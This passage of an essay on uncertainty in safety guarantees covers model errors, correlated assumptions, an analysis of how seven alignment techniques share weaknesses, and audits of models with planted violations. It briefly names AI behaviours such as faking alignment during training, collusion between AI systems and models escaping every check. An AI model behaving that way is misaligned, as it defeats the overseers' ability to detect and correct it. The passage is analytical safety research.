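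Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Machine-checked proofs greatly reduce errors of calculation, but not the other two. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model error. Its designers understood the physics but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Errors like this are common enough to matter more than the very small probabilities being estimated. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth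 had not survived. The collider had run for five years before anyone pointed this out. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original bound still held. P(X | not A) matters as well as P(not A) because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The formula also shows that a theorem with a weaker bound can be better if its assumptions are more likely to be true. Suppose a second theorem limits the failure rate to one in 10,000, and people are 99.5% confident in its assumptions. If the failure rate is again 10% when the assumptions are false, the total is about 0.06%, an eighth of the total for the theorem with the one-in-a-million bound.

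### Assumptions that fail together

Adding another guarantee can reduce the doubt further. Suppose two guarantees each have a 5% chance of resting on false assumptions, and the 10% failure rate applies only if both do. If their assumptions fail independently, there is a 0.25% chance that both fail, which adds 0.025 percentage points to the total risk. If both guarantees depend on the same doubtful assumption, the contribution is still 0.5 percentage points.

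Ord and colleagues praise a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments with different grounds, each covering cases where the earlier ones fail. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they were stable instead, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If they lost their charge, similar black holes would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see, unless the black holes grew too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues still thought the stakes were too high for the report to be the final word.

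Methods for aligning AI rest on less varied grounds. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failure, have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent and a 10% chance if their failures are perfectly correlated. They then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems, or a model that pretends to be aligned from early in training.

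Two of the techniques, training on AI feedback and training a strong model with a weaker one's labels, were vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human feedback was vulnerable to five of those six, so combining all three adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, complement each other much better. The only weakness they clearly share is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness, which is a failure of the assumption that use resembles testing.

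Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It records whether a technique has a weakness, not how likely the weakness is to matter, and it is based on their reading of the literature instead of experiments. It also covers training methods, most of which come with no formal guarantee. But its question is the right one for guarantees too, because two theorems with different mathematics may both assume that next year's users will behave like this year's.

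Developers can partly test whether safeguards fail together by running several checks on the same set of models with planted violations and counting how many models escape every check. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest a shared weakness. On the hardest models, nine of twelve tools left the investigator doing worse than it did with ordinary conversation alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. This may be partly because the same AI investigator used every tool. A different investigator might make different mistakes, but a low joint failure rate would still be evidence only about the kinds of violation that people had thought to plant.
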